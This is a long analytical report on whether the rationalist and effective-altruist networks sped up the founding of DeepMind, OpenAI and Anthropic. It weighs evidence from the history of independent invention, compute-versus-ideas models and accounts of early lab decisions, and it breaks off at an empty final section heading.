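# Would frontier AI labs have arisen without the rationalist community?

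## What is being asked, and what would count as evidence

Several of the people who first warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might wipe out humanity also helped start the companies that now build it. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has argued for more than two decades that powerful AI could kill everyone, introduced the founders of the London start-up DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile. A group of OpenAI staff with similar worries later left to found a third company, Anthropic. Critics conclude that the movement around Yudkowsky sped up the development of the technology it feared. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) made that charge to general readers, but it also comes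 from inside the movement. Oliver Habryka, whose team runs the movement's main website, wrote in Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that the community seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", and that a world without any of the three companies would feel better.

Others reply that cheap chips, large datasets and commercial demand would have produced such companies anyway. Nobody can rerun the 2010s without the movement, so the evidence is indirect, and mostly concerns what people outside it were doing at the time and why.

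### The people and the labs

The rationalist community consists of the people and institutions that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Its members try to reason better, using probability theory and the psychology of bias, and many came to see AI as the greatest danger humanity faces. Yudkowsky founded its research organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000 and its community blog, LessWrong, in 2009 (TIME, 2023). The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

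Effective altruism, whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, is separate from the rationalist community but overlaps heavily with it. In an early survey of 813 effective altruists, nearly a third had heard of the idea through LessWrong. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* names Yudkowsky as a key influence on effective altruism's founders. Many of the relevant people belong to both movements, or to neither but took their money or ideas, so this report uses the wider term "rationalist networks" for the rationalist community together with the effective altruists, funders and AI-risk researchers closely tied to it.

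A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best level of its time. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That threshold can't be used to identify earlier frontier labs, because training the models that started the current boom took far fewer operations. Many frontier labs say they are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

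### Three questions that people run together

Would frontier labs exist if rationalist networks had never existed? If so, when would they have appeared? And what would they have been like: who would own them, what would they publish, and how much would they spend on safety?

The rationalist community could have affected when frontier labs appeared, or what form they took, without affecting whether they appeared. Perhaps such labs were certain to appear, but would have come four years later without the community. Or perhaps they would have appeared on almost the same date, but inside advertising companies and with no safety teams. Within two sentences, Habryka goes from claiming a "pretty substantial role in the founding" of the labs to claiming an effect on timelines. The second claim needs much more support than the first, because a person can play a substantial role in founding something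 that would have existed anyway.

Whether a speed-up was bad is a separate question. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, quoted Habryka's message in 2023 and agreed that the influence was remarkable, but gave it "a different valence". Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes the fullest recent version of the accusation in *What just happened?* (2026). He declines to say with confidence that faster progress harmed the world. His complaint is that people achieved the opposite of what they said they wanted.

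Suppose a bin catches fire on a busy street and a passer-by phones the fire brigade. The call brings the fire engine, but if the passer-by had stayed at home, someone else would have phoned, perhaps forty seconds later. Those forty seconds are the *counterfactual delay*. For AI, it is how much later a given milestone would have come without rationalist networks. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards. It is high on the busy street and low on an empty road at night. If five people phone at once, the engine's arrival is *overdetermined*, meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

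Altman tweeted in 2023 that nobody had done more to accelerate AGI than Yudkowsky, the Catalan newspaper Ara reports. Taken at face value, the tweet is good evidence that Yudkowsky helped bring the labs about, but much weaker evidence on whether someone else would have played that role without him.

It is also somewhat unclear what we are supposed to imagine away. Without the networks, the people in them would still exist. A gifted physicist who went into AI because of a LessWrong essay might otherwise have gone into finance, or might have gone into AI anyway and worked at Google. The first possibility slows AI down and the second may not, and people who make the accusation usually don't say which they mean.

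### How the models work

A neural network uses a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. To train it, a program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeats this an enormous number of times. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, or about one three-hundredth of California's threshold.

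Most of that work is *pretraining*, in which the network processes a vast amount of text and predicts each next token. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything, and the supply of examples is nearly as large as the internet.

The *transformer*, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, made this practical at scale. Earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words in a training passage at once and learns how much weight each word should give to the others. Graphics chips are good at parallel calculation, so the design let researchers train far larger networks in a reasonable time.

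A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to measurements, for how prediction error falls as networks are scaled up. In its simplest form, error is proportional to C^(−b), where C is training compute and b is a small constant. OpenAI researchers reported a b of about 0.05 in 2020, which means that ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%. The curve held over many orders of magnitude, so a lab could forecast what a huge training run would achieve before paying for it. The *scaling hypothesis* is the bolder claim that simple networks keep gaining general abilities, and not just lower error, as model size, data and compute grow. The blogger henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), argues that without scaling laws there would have been no appetite for training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a guess about investors, and henryaj concedes in the same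 post that the counterfactual is unknown.

A pretrained model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains it towards outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second network scores highly. People who make the accusation cite RLHF because researchers in rationalist networks helped invent it as a safety measure, and it then became part of how commercial chatbots are trained.

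### Limited by compute or limited by ideas

Much of the disagreement about speed arises because people's intuitions tend to resemble one of two simplified models, neither of which is true.

In the compute-limited model, powerful AI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough. One eager lab cannot change that date, but it can make progress start earlier and so spread it over a longer period. At any moment there may be a *compute overhang*, meaning hardware already cheap enough to train much stronger AI than anyone has yet tried to train. An eager lab uses up that slack. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years, and one lab is willing to spend eight times as much as its rivals. It can then afford a given training run three halvings, or six years, before they can, and the world sees an impressive chatbot six years early. Once every lab is spending as much as it can, the head start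 is gone and the rate of progress again depends on the price of chips.

In the idea-limited model, powerful AI arrives once a sequence of ideas has been found and tried, and the price of chips hardly matters. The steps would include the transformer, the bet on very large language models, and RLHF. Each step requires someone to think of it and risk money on it. If a lab takes one step three years before anyone else would have, the steps that build on it can all come three years sooner, and so can powerful AI. The speedup may be even larger, because others see from a success what is possible and join in. One eager lab can therefore matter a great deal in this model, provided that few others would have made the same bet.

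Altman's recollections suggest that few people would have set out to build AGI without the rationalist community. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), he described AGI as so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to someone who wanted to start an AGI project. But a founder has reasons to remember the early days as lonely. The methods could also have been popular even if the goal was not. Google bought DeepMind that same year, and a company can train ever larger networks to improve its products without mentioning AGI.

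If AI needs both enough compute and the right ideas, it arrives only when the later of the two is ready, and getting the other one sooner doesn't make AI arrive earlier. The constraint may change over time. It could have been ideas in 2018 and chips a few years later. Compute and ideas can also partly replace each other, since a better algorithm needs less compute and a bigger computer can make up for a worse algorithm.

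A more awkward problem for the compute-limited view is that chip supply grows when AI products succeed. Ngo points out that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. If an early chatbot sets off spending on that scale, the lab that released it has also brought forward the date when enough hardware is available. Ngo accuses safety researchers of always locating the true bottleneck in whatever they had not yet decided to speed up. This is a fair warning about motives, although some bottleneck may still exist.

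The two models predict different histories. If compute was the constraint, unconnected labs should have reached similar results at about the same time, soon after the hardware allowed it. If ideas were the constraint, there should be periods when several labs had the money, chips and published methods to get those results, but only one tried.

### What counts as independent evidence

This is why labs without rationalist ties matter so much to the argument. If they were working toward the same outcome on their own, the networks were replaceable. But such a lab counts fully as evidence of this only where it was not copying a lab that had those ties. On the busy street, a second person who reaches for a phone is evidence that the first caller was replaceable if they are reacting to the smoke, but not if they are phoning because the first caller shouted "Fire!"

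OpenAI drew the most attention to its work twice, with GPT-3 in 2020 and with ChatGPT in November 2022. The strongest evidence is therefore what labs unconnected to the rationalist community did before GPT-3. Work between the two releases is weaker evidence, and a language model that a company began in 2023 is very weak evidence of whether the company would have begun it unprompted. Later work can still show that the skill and money to build frontier AI exist well outside rationalist networks. For example, henryaj describes a recent open model from a Chinese lab as nearly equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, at a fraction of the price. But such a model doesn't show that anyone there would have gone first, and henryaj thinks American efforts spurred the lab on.

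Dates are only a rough guide, because ideas also spread in the time between major public releases. Ngo credits OpenAI's scaling-laws paper, which came out a few months before GPT-3, with making academic researchers realise that AGI was plausible. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind already knowing that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. Irving could not tell the new colleagues this outright but urged them to do more on language, and in Ngo's account DeepMind needed Irving's arrival to consolidate its push into large language models. The example shows how one lab can follow another without leaving a trace in the published record, though it isn't direct evidence about unconnected labs, because DeepMind had rationalist ties of its own.

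Conversely, an absence of rivals doesn't prove that nobody else would have acted, because an early leader can discourage others from starting. On October 1, 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, emailed its board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (the email is reproduced from court records in Willison, 2026). The email doesn't establish that the tactic worked. Altman also wanted to move "before Stability or someone else does", so he thought at the time that Stability, a rival AI company, or another group could take this particular step if OpenAI didn't.

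Finally, almost every lab has some tie to rationalists. The tie is strong if rationalist arguments led a founder to start the company or a funder to pay for it. It is weak if a few employees read LessWrong, as they do at almost every large lab. The New York Times profile describes regular encounters with staff of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career, and young rationalists took jobs at Google as well as at OpenAI. If one such reader is enough to make a lab "rationalist", no independent evidence can exist and the accusation can't be tested. But counting only avowed rationalists would make OpenAI itself look nearly independent, which can't be right either. The useful question for each lab is whether the people who chose its direction and paid for its computers would have chosen differently without rationalist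 networks.

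## The case that frontier AI would have come at about the same time

People who think the rationalists made little difference to the dates don't have to deny any of the stories about introductions and early funding. They can grant that Yudkowsky led DeepMind's founders to Thiel and that Altman took the warnings seriously, and still hold that someone would have built much the same thing within a year or so. Their argument goes roughly like this:

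1. To train a frontier model, a lab needs fast chips, an enormous amount of text, a network design that works at scale, and a lot of money.
2. All of these were arriving for other reasons. Gamers paid for the early development of graphics chips, the public filled the web with text, Google researchers designed the transformer while working on translation, and advertising had made several technology companies very rich.
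3. Many capable groups wanted machines that could understand language or think, some for profit and some out of scientific curiosity.
4. When the inputs to an invention are available and many capable groups want it, one of them soon makes it. If that group drops out, another takes its place.
5. So without rationalist networks, the first frontier labs would have had different names and founders, but would have appeared at about the same time.

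Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop RLHF, has defended a narrower version of this argument, limited to RLHF, against Habryka. The general version depends mostly on whether enough people wanted frontier AI without rationalists telling them to pursue it, and on how long a delay still counts as "soon".

### Who else wanted thinking machines

The idea that machines might think, and might then overtake us, is much older than LessWrong. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the expectation of a "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, to a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann. They identify a forerunner in the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a law of accelerating progress from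 how fast coal output doubled. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in print in 1983 that the singularity was coming. In a 1993 paper for NASA, he made an argument close to the one above, that superintelligent machines would be so valuable to whoever had them first that people would stop at nothing to build them.

The rationalist community was one of several sources spreading ideas that were already in circulation. Yudkowsky himself took up the idea of smarter-than-human AI from Vinge as a teenager. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote widely read books comparing the growth of computing power with estimates of what the brain can do. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that reading Kurzweil around 2001 helped persuade him that human-level AI was coming. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and most people who didn't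 follow AI had probably still seen it depicted in *The Terminator*.

Some of the people with this ambition also had money. In an interview in 2000, when Google was two years old, its co-founder Larry Page called artificial intelligence "the ultimate version of Google", meaning a search engine that would understand everything on the web. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012. Page's ambition is probably better evidence for this view than Turing's or Vinge's, because Page could pay for the computers.

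Several leading researchers began working on AI years before LessWrong existed. Geoffrey Hinton started on neural networks in the 1970s because he wanted to know how the brain learns, and he became widely known for warning about AI's dangers only in 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, joined Hinton's group as a student in the early 2000s. Yann LeCun has worked on learning machines since the 1980s and regards talk of AI wiping out humanity as nonsense. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented the type of network that dominated language processing before the transformer, has said for decades that he wants to build a machine that learns to become smarter than he is.

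Rationalists clearly didn't invent the goal of building thinking machines, but it is less clear that the goal was enough to produce frontier labs. Schmidhuber held it as openly as anyone and co-founded a company, Nnaisense, in 2014, but it never became a frontier lab. Altman recalls that in 2014 people were afraid to be seen talking to an AGI project, which is consistent with the idea being familiar from films and paperbacks but still disreputable as a business plan. Someone could also want to build thinking machines without wanting to spend millions of dollars on predicting the next word of web pages.

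Fisher and Severini argue that believing in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. If so, whoever spread the belief among people with money may have changed the pace of AI development, even if the belief was old. They also say *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, hugely influenced elite opinion about AI's dangers. Bostrom belongs to rationalist networks.

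### The record of independent discovery

The usual evidence that someone else would step in if one inventor dropped out is that different people have often invented the same thing independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton called these repeated inventions and discoveries "multiples". The legal scholar Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that surveys of significant new technologies show that almost all were invented simultaneously or nearly so.

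Merton treated even discoveries made by only one person as multiples. As the historian John Hedley Brooke summarises the argument, scientists' anxiety about priority is evidence that others would have made these "singletons" if the winner had not got there first. On this view, someone else would have made Darwin's discovery. This is somewhat plausible, since people usually worry about being first only when they have rivals. But we should be a little wary of an argument in which both shared and solitary discoveries count as support.

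Merton was more careful than many who cite him. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. Nobody knows how many investigators that takes, because historians usually don't see the people who tried and failed, so they can't work out the odds. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of people on a problem, its solution could become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

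Merton also thought that a scientific genius makes discoveries that a considerable number of lesser scientists would eventually have made between them. If the same is true in AI, other people could have replaced the rationalists' contribution, but perhaps not quickly.

A list of multiples can't be used to estimate how common they are, because its compilers went looking for them. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, tried to fix this by starting with about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970 listed on Wikipedia. For each one, Potter checked whether anyone else had described a workable version, made a serious attempt, or succeeded. He tried to leave out copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock developed after getting a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made.

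Potter found some kind of multiple effort for 105 of the inventions, and for 72 of those, more than one effort succeeded or came close. That makes the general argument respectable, but it is well short of "almost all". For more than 60% of the most important inventions of the period, Potter found no second success or near-success. In some of these cases, that is surely because the first inventor's success made a second one pointless, but we can't tell how many.

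### The Mechanize essay

The boldest recent statement of this view is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. They write that the "tech tree", the order in which technologies depend on one another, is "discovered, not forged".

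People who think frontier AI would have come at about the same time offer two kinds of evidence. One is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray brought almost identical telephone designs to the patent office on the same day. The other is convergence between societies that had no contact. When Cortés reached Mexico, he found irrigation, street grids, currency, tax collectors and a standing army.

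Barnett and colleagues then apply the pattern to language models. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, only about two years after this precondition was met.

The two-year gap doesn't limit how much difference any one group can have made, because it separates the earliest possible date from the actual date in a world that contained OpenAI. It shows that nobody could have trained such a model much earlier, but not when another lab would have done so without OpenAI. We'd expect a short gap if many labs were about to train such a model, but also if one unusually eager lab trained it soon after it became possible while the others were working on other things.

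The essay argues against the hope that people can permanently steer AI away from full automation. It isn't about rationalists, and its conclusion could be right even if they mattered a good deal. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and describe the remaining choice as "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves". They end with an advertisement for engineers to help them do so. In a reply, *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller, a self-described technological determinist, defends the idea that a society's mode of production largely predicts its character. One can believe that too without having a view on whether a particular machine arrives in 2022 or 2030.

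### How long is "soon"?

Historians of invention often treat gaps of a decade or more as small. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's cases fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes the Wright brothers' 1903 flight as only just behind the earliest feasible date for powered flight, the late 1880s. Fifteen years is a short time in the history of transport, but in an argument about AI it would be a far longer delay than most of the accusers allege.

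The Wright brothers' date comes from a second project of Potter's, in which he asked the AI model Claude to estimate when each major invention first became possible. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces the main results. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters appeared within ten years of the date at which Claude judged them straightforward to make, and all appeared within fifty. Potter is not sure these estimates are accurate. If they are, they support the view that AI would not have been delayed for long, although a quarter of the post-1900 inventions took more than a decade.

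The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects direct measurements of how often researchers duplicate one another. A 1966 survey of scientists and a study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 both imply only a 2–3% chance that somebody else is about to finish a given project. If that chance holds every year after the original researcher gives up, the odds are better than even that nobody makes the discovery in the next twenty years.

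But those are average papers, most of which don't matter much, and important problems attract more researchers. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy therefore tries a higher figure for important ideas, a 10% chance each year that someone else has the idea. The probability that nobody does in twenty years is then 0.9^20, or about 12%.

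Clancy calls this a lot of redundancy, which is fair if the question is whether we'd have the idea at all. But at 10% a year, the chance that someone has stepped in doesn't pass one half until the seventh year, and the average wait is ten years. Anyone who says that frontier AI would have come at about the same time is assuming an annual chance of around 50%, which would give even odds of a replacement within a year. That may be right for a problem as crowded as the most popular proteins, but we can't get the number for frontier AI from the general history of invention.

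It would help to know how many people saw in advance how valuable frontier AI would be. Clancy thinks redundancy is high for ideas that everyone can see will be big, and low for those that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Better translation and better search were obviously worth having, and large companies were working on both. Before GPT-3, it was probably less obvious that a vastly larger text predictor would be worth its cost. Potter partly answers this concern by finding that independent invention by more than one person is common across his whole list, which includes both inventions whose importance was plain at the time and others, like electrical induction, that people appreciated only later. He regards this as weak evidence because he didn't compare the two groups.

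### Inventions that nobody bothered to make

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025), the fullest reply to Mechanize, disputes the claim that societies reliably invent what they can. Mesoamericans put wheels on toys, and the Maya built a paved causeway over sixty miles long, but nobody used carts. The standard explanation is that they had no animals to pull them. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded them with packs instead. He also cites the Romans' durable concrete, which engineers have only recently worked out how to reproduce.

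These cases refute the strict version of the Mechanize thesis, but they are weak evidence about Silicon Valley, which has venture capital that Inca engineers lacked. In Potter's second data set, 29 of the 30 inventions delayed by more than a century came before 1900, and the delays have shrunk steadily since. The laser's predecessor, the maser, is a closer comparison. Its scientific and technical ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them in the 1950s, when physics was crowded, well funded and competitive.

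Published work can also go unnoticed. Other scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity for decades, until several rediscovered them independently. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* takes this to show that Mendel made little difference, but it also shows that an inevitable discovery can come a generation late.

Drago also complains that the Mechanize thesis is unfalsifiable. If a technology hasn't arrived, defenders of the thesis can say that it offers no decisive advantage yet, or that we haven't waited long enough. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning in roughly this way. The complaint is sound against the claim that a technology will come eventually, but it has less force against the claim that frontier AI would have come by 2025 without the rationalists, because that can be tested against what labs unconnected to them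 were doing in the years before.

Drago's own example of people changing the course of technology is the AI industry. Google published the transformer when secrecy might have been more profitable, wealthy donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff expected little from it. He concludes that the world is now decades closer to general intelligence, and cites how far experts' forecasts have shortened since 2020. Those forecasts are poor evidence for a speed-up of decades, since forecasts also shorten when forecasters discover that they were wrong. The choices themselves are better evidence that people can change when a technology arrives, though the rationalists had no part in Google's decision to publish. They are more likely to have made a difference through the donations to OpenAI, because commercial demand alone had not yet paid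 for a project that offered its funders no return.

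## The case that rationalist networks brought frontier AI forward by years

People who think rationalist networks made a large difference point out that in the early 2010s, companies paid researchers to improve search, translation and advertising, but hardly anyone would pay for an attempt to build AGI. Many of the few people willing to do so had come to the idea through rationalist writing or rationalist friends. They founded and funded labs with AGI as the stated aim. That aim gave the labs a reason to attempt large, general training runs that a product team would have struggled to justify. Once the runs worked, other companies and investors no longer needed unusual beliefs to want to do the same.

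On this account, chips, data and published methods were necessary but available to anyone, while people willing to bet on them were scarce, as in the idea-limited model. But an early start brings later steps forward only if those steps depended on it. If DeepMind had started in 2014 instead of 2010, GPT-3 would have come later only if something DeepMind did in those four years helped bring it about.

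### Belief before money

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, argues that the leaders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted the community's early arguments about AGI and founded their labs as a roundabout plan to prevent extinction. AGI was then close to a taboo subject, and researchers remembered several "AI winters", when funding had collapsed after inflated promises. People who only wanted to make money had safer options. Without these founders, he argues, the profit motive wouldn't have led anyone else to start such labs, or not for a long time. In a 2023 tweet that Salon reads as partly a taunt, Altman likewise credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding when AGI was "extremely outside the Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without looking foolish.

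This seems right about who was willing to start an AGI lab in 2010. But Ruthenis was asking what would happen if the three labs shut down at the time of writing, when chatbots were already popular. Ruthenis guessed that other companies would go on crudely scaling up language models, and that the business world might then take a few more decades to stumble on AGI. That long delay depends on Ruthenis's view that language models are not AGI and that scaling them is mostly harmless. Frontier labs have since built their most capable general systems on language models. If scaling them is a large part of the route to AGI, then the companies Ruthenis expected to carry on would have replaced the three labs.

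Warnings about superintelligent AI could also encourage people to build it. Those who said it might kill everyone also said it was achievable and supremely powerful, and a listener could believe this while feeling confident about handling the danger. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that software entrepreneurs reacted this way, and that their labs went on to make the greatest breakthroughs in AI of his lifetime. He expects governments to react similarly. If activists convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, he argues, it will fund military AI research instead of stopping private research.

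Landau-Taylor cites early investments and grants, such as the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, directed to OpenAI in 2017. He also describes how, from 2015, effective altruist leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences. Leading figures began to speak publicly against the labs only in 2022. He thinks this recruiting pipeline found, inspired and sometimes trained a substantial fraction of the labs' top researchers. He gives no figure, and one would be hard to produce because it would have to exclude people who were going to work on neural networks anyway. Still, recruitment may have had a larger effect than any single investment or grant, because a lab can replace a missing investor more easily than a few dozen unusually good researchers.

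He also says the result was predictable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, why a campaign to raise awareness of AGI would help when it could inspire people to build it faster. Both already knew the objection and agreed it was entirely plausible. As he remembers it, neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk.

The story is more relevant to blame than to the size of the speed-up, but the prediction is still some evidence. Someone who thought the warnings made no difference would have had no particular reason to expect AGI labs to come from the audience for them. Landau-Taylor also says that he and others were wrong about the cause of the race. They had imagined safety researchers sprinting towards AGI because of a Space Race with credible foreign projects, but American companies competed for profit instead. This helps the other side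 a little, because companies can compete for profit without believers. It suggests that the believers mattered most in the years before the profits were visible, so the size of their effect depends on how long those years would otherwise have lasted.

### From belief to large training runs

A lab full of believers speeds up progress only if it does something that others would not have done. The most persuasive example is GPT-3. According to henryaj's retelling of journalist Karen Hao's account, Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips to OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to use all of them to train one language model. Many OpenAI researchers doubted it would work, and some thought scaling up gradually would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, and other leaders backed him.

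Many people hesitated even inside a lab whose whole purpose was AGI, so it is hard to imagine a product team elsewhere getting ten thousand chips for the same experiment. henryaj, who counts Amodei among the early effective altruists, doubts that anyone else was spending millions of dollars on training language models, or wanted to.

Microsoft's part in this story is some evidence for the other side. It supplied the chips, and it didn't need rationalist arguments to decide, before GPT-3 existed, that OpenAI was worth a large investment. But OpenAI was already an established lab, so we can't infer from the investment whether Microsoft would have assembled such a team itself.

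The first GPT model did not need a supercomputer, as GPT-3 later did. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, points out that less than a decade ago a researcher could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips, well within a university's means. In theory a university lab could have made the breakthrough behind GPT, but OpenAI made it in 2018. This looks like the idea-limited pattern, in which several groups have the means and only one tries. But Google had published the transformer architecture only the year before, so universities had had little time to try. The example also doesn't show why OpenAI tried. A researcher there could have trained the first GPT out of curiosity about language, with no thought of superintelligence.

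A general objection to all such stories is that in a competitive industry, someone soon takes any easy step that is available. Christiano relies on something like this when he says we should expect safety researchers' accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and they were under little market pressure before ChatGPT, so an easy step could have gone untaken for some time. This fits Clancy's suggestion that redundancy is low for ideas whose importance people see only afterwards. The reply is a good reason not to assume that someone else would have taken the same step within months, but it doesn't establish whether the delay would have been one year or eight.

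### Labs that produce more labs

The speed-up could have grown over time, because one lab's existence made others more likely. Anthropic grew out of OpenAI, and by April 2023 it had announced that it was raising $5 billion and meant to outdo OpenAI. The economist Tyler Cowen, writing in Marginal Revolution, took this as a sign that one cannot separate an interest in funding AI safety from AI progress. Habryka had similarly complained a few months earlier that Anthropic just adds another player to an arms race, unless one trusts its leaders to be more careful than everyone else.

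Anthropic was very close behind OpenAI in building a powerful chatbot. According to henryaj, it released the first version of Claude as a private preview before ChatGPT came out, so the delay might have been short if OpenAI alone had vanished in the autumn of 2022. But without rationalist networks, Anthropic probably wouldn't have existed either, so its closeness to OpenAI is no evidence that the networks were replaceable. We will tend to estimate a smaller delay if we imagine history without one particular lab than if we imagine it without the belief that led to several of them.

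### A small share of AI, a large share of AGI

Habryka's claim about timelines comes from a discussion about closing an office. In August 2021 Lightcone, the organisation he runs, opened a workspace in Berkeley for people concerned with AI risk and related causes. Five or six hundred people used it, and the rent alone was $70,000 a month. In January 2023 he and his colleague Ben Pace told its users that it would close, and that March they published their messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. AI timelines were only one of their reasons. The collapse of FTX, the fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major effective altruist donor, had shaken Habryka's trust in the whole ecosystem. Pace complained that the ecosystem's resources were going to projects, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that did not embody the values he cared about. It was Habryka who argued that the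 community had sped up AI, and he took this seriously enough to doubt whether his own work had been good for the world.

He made part of his argument in October 2022, before ChatGPT, so he didn't construct it to explain the boom that followed. He observed that people worried about AGI had made a very large share of the progress towards it. He inferred that progress would have been substantially slower without them, and that people who think about AGI all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher. Another explanation, which he thought somewhat less likely, was that the community selects for intelligence and openness to weird ideas.

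If thinking about AGI makes people productive, spreading the idea speeds up AI even when it reaches people who already work in the field. If the community merely attracts gifted people, its effect is smaller, because some of them would have worked on AI anyway.

In 2026, two LessWrong commenters argued about whether people who work on AI safety end up speeding AI along. They were commenting on short posts by Nikola Jurkovic, who writes there about AI safety and had urged readers to encourage smart friends in other fields to switch to safety work. One commenter thought that the safety community had done a fairly small share of all the work on making AI more capable, but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, and that this was how it came to help create the labs. Because belief in AGI was common by 2026, the commenter expected that persuading one more person to work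 on safety would accelerate AI much less than it once had.

The other commenter replied that belief in AGI had become a poor guide to who drives progress. They argued that many researchers now talk about AGI because it is socially acceptable, while the people who work out for themselves what advanced AI will look like still produce the roadmap and often build what is on it. They gave the example of Anthropic, whose staff take recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) more seriously than most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI do. The commenter thinks this helped Anthropic catch up with both companies from far behind, and arguably overtake them. They also argued that helping to create AGI labs should count as capabilities work, which would make the safety community's share of the past decade's progress very large.

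Anthropic's rise supports this case less than it seems to, because its founders had already run some of the world's largest training projects at OpenAI and so started with rare practical knowledge as well as unusual beliefs. The two commenters disagree much more about 2026 than about the past. Both think the safety community mattered because so few other people in machine learning were aiming at AGI.

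This shared premise doesn't by itself establish how much the networks contributed. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a thousand people work on AI, twenty of them aim at AGI, and ten of those twenty came from rationalist networks. The networks then supply 1% of the field but half of the work on AGI. Which figure better measures their contribution depends on what the other 980 people would have done without them. The transformer came out of research on translation, so people who never mention AGI can still produce essential parts of it. The networks' contribution was closer to 1% if those people were on course to build large general models just by improving their products, and closer to half if they would have kept improving narrow tools until somebody showed them a reason to stop.

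Even if rationalist networks produced half of the progress, it would not follow that progress would have been half as fast without them. Suppose one lab publishes a result in March that another lab would have published in June. The first lab gets all of the credit, although the result came only three months sooner. If this happens every year for a decade, the first lab can get credit for most of the field's achievements without ever being more than three months ahead. So Habryka's observation about shares, which seems to be true, supports a large speed-up only if there is also some reason to think that the runners-up were far behind.

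### Was anyone close behind?

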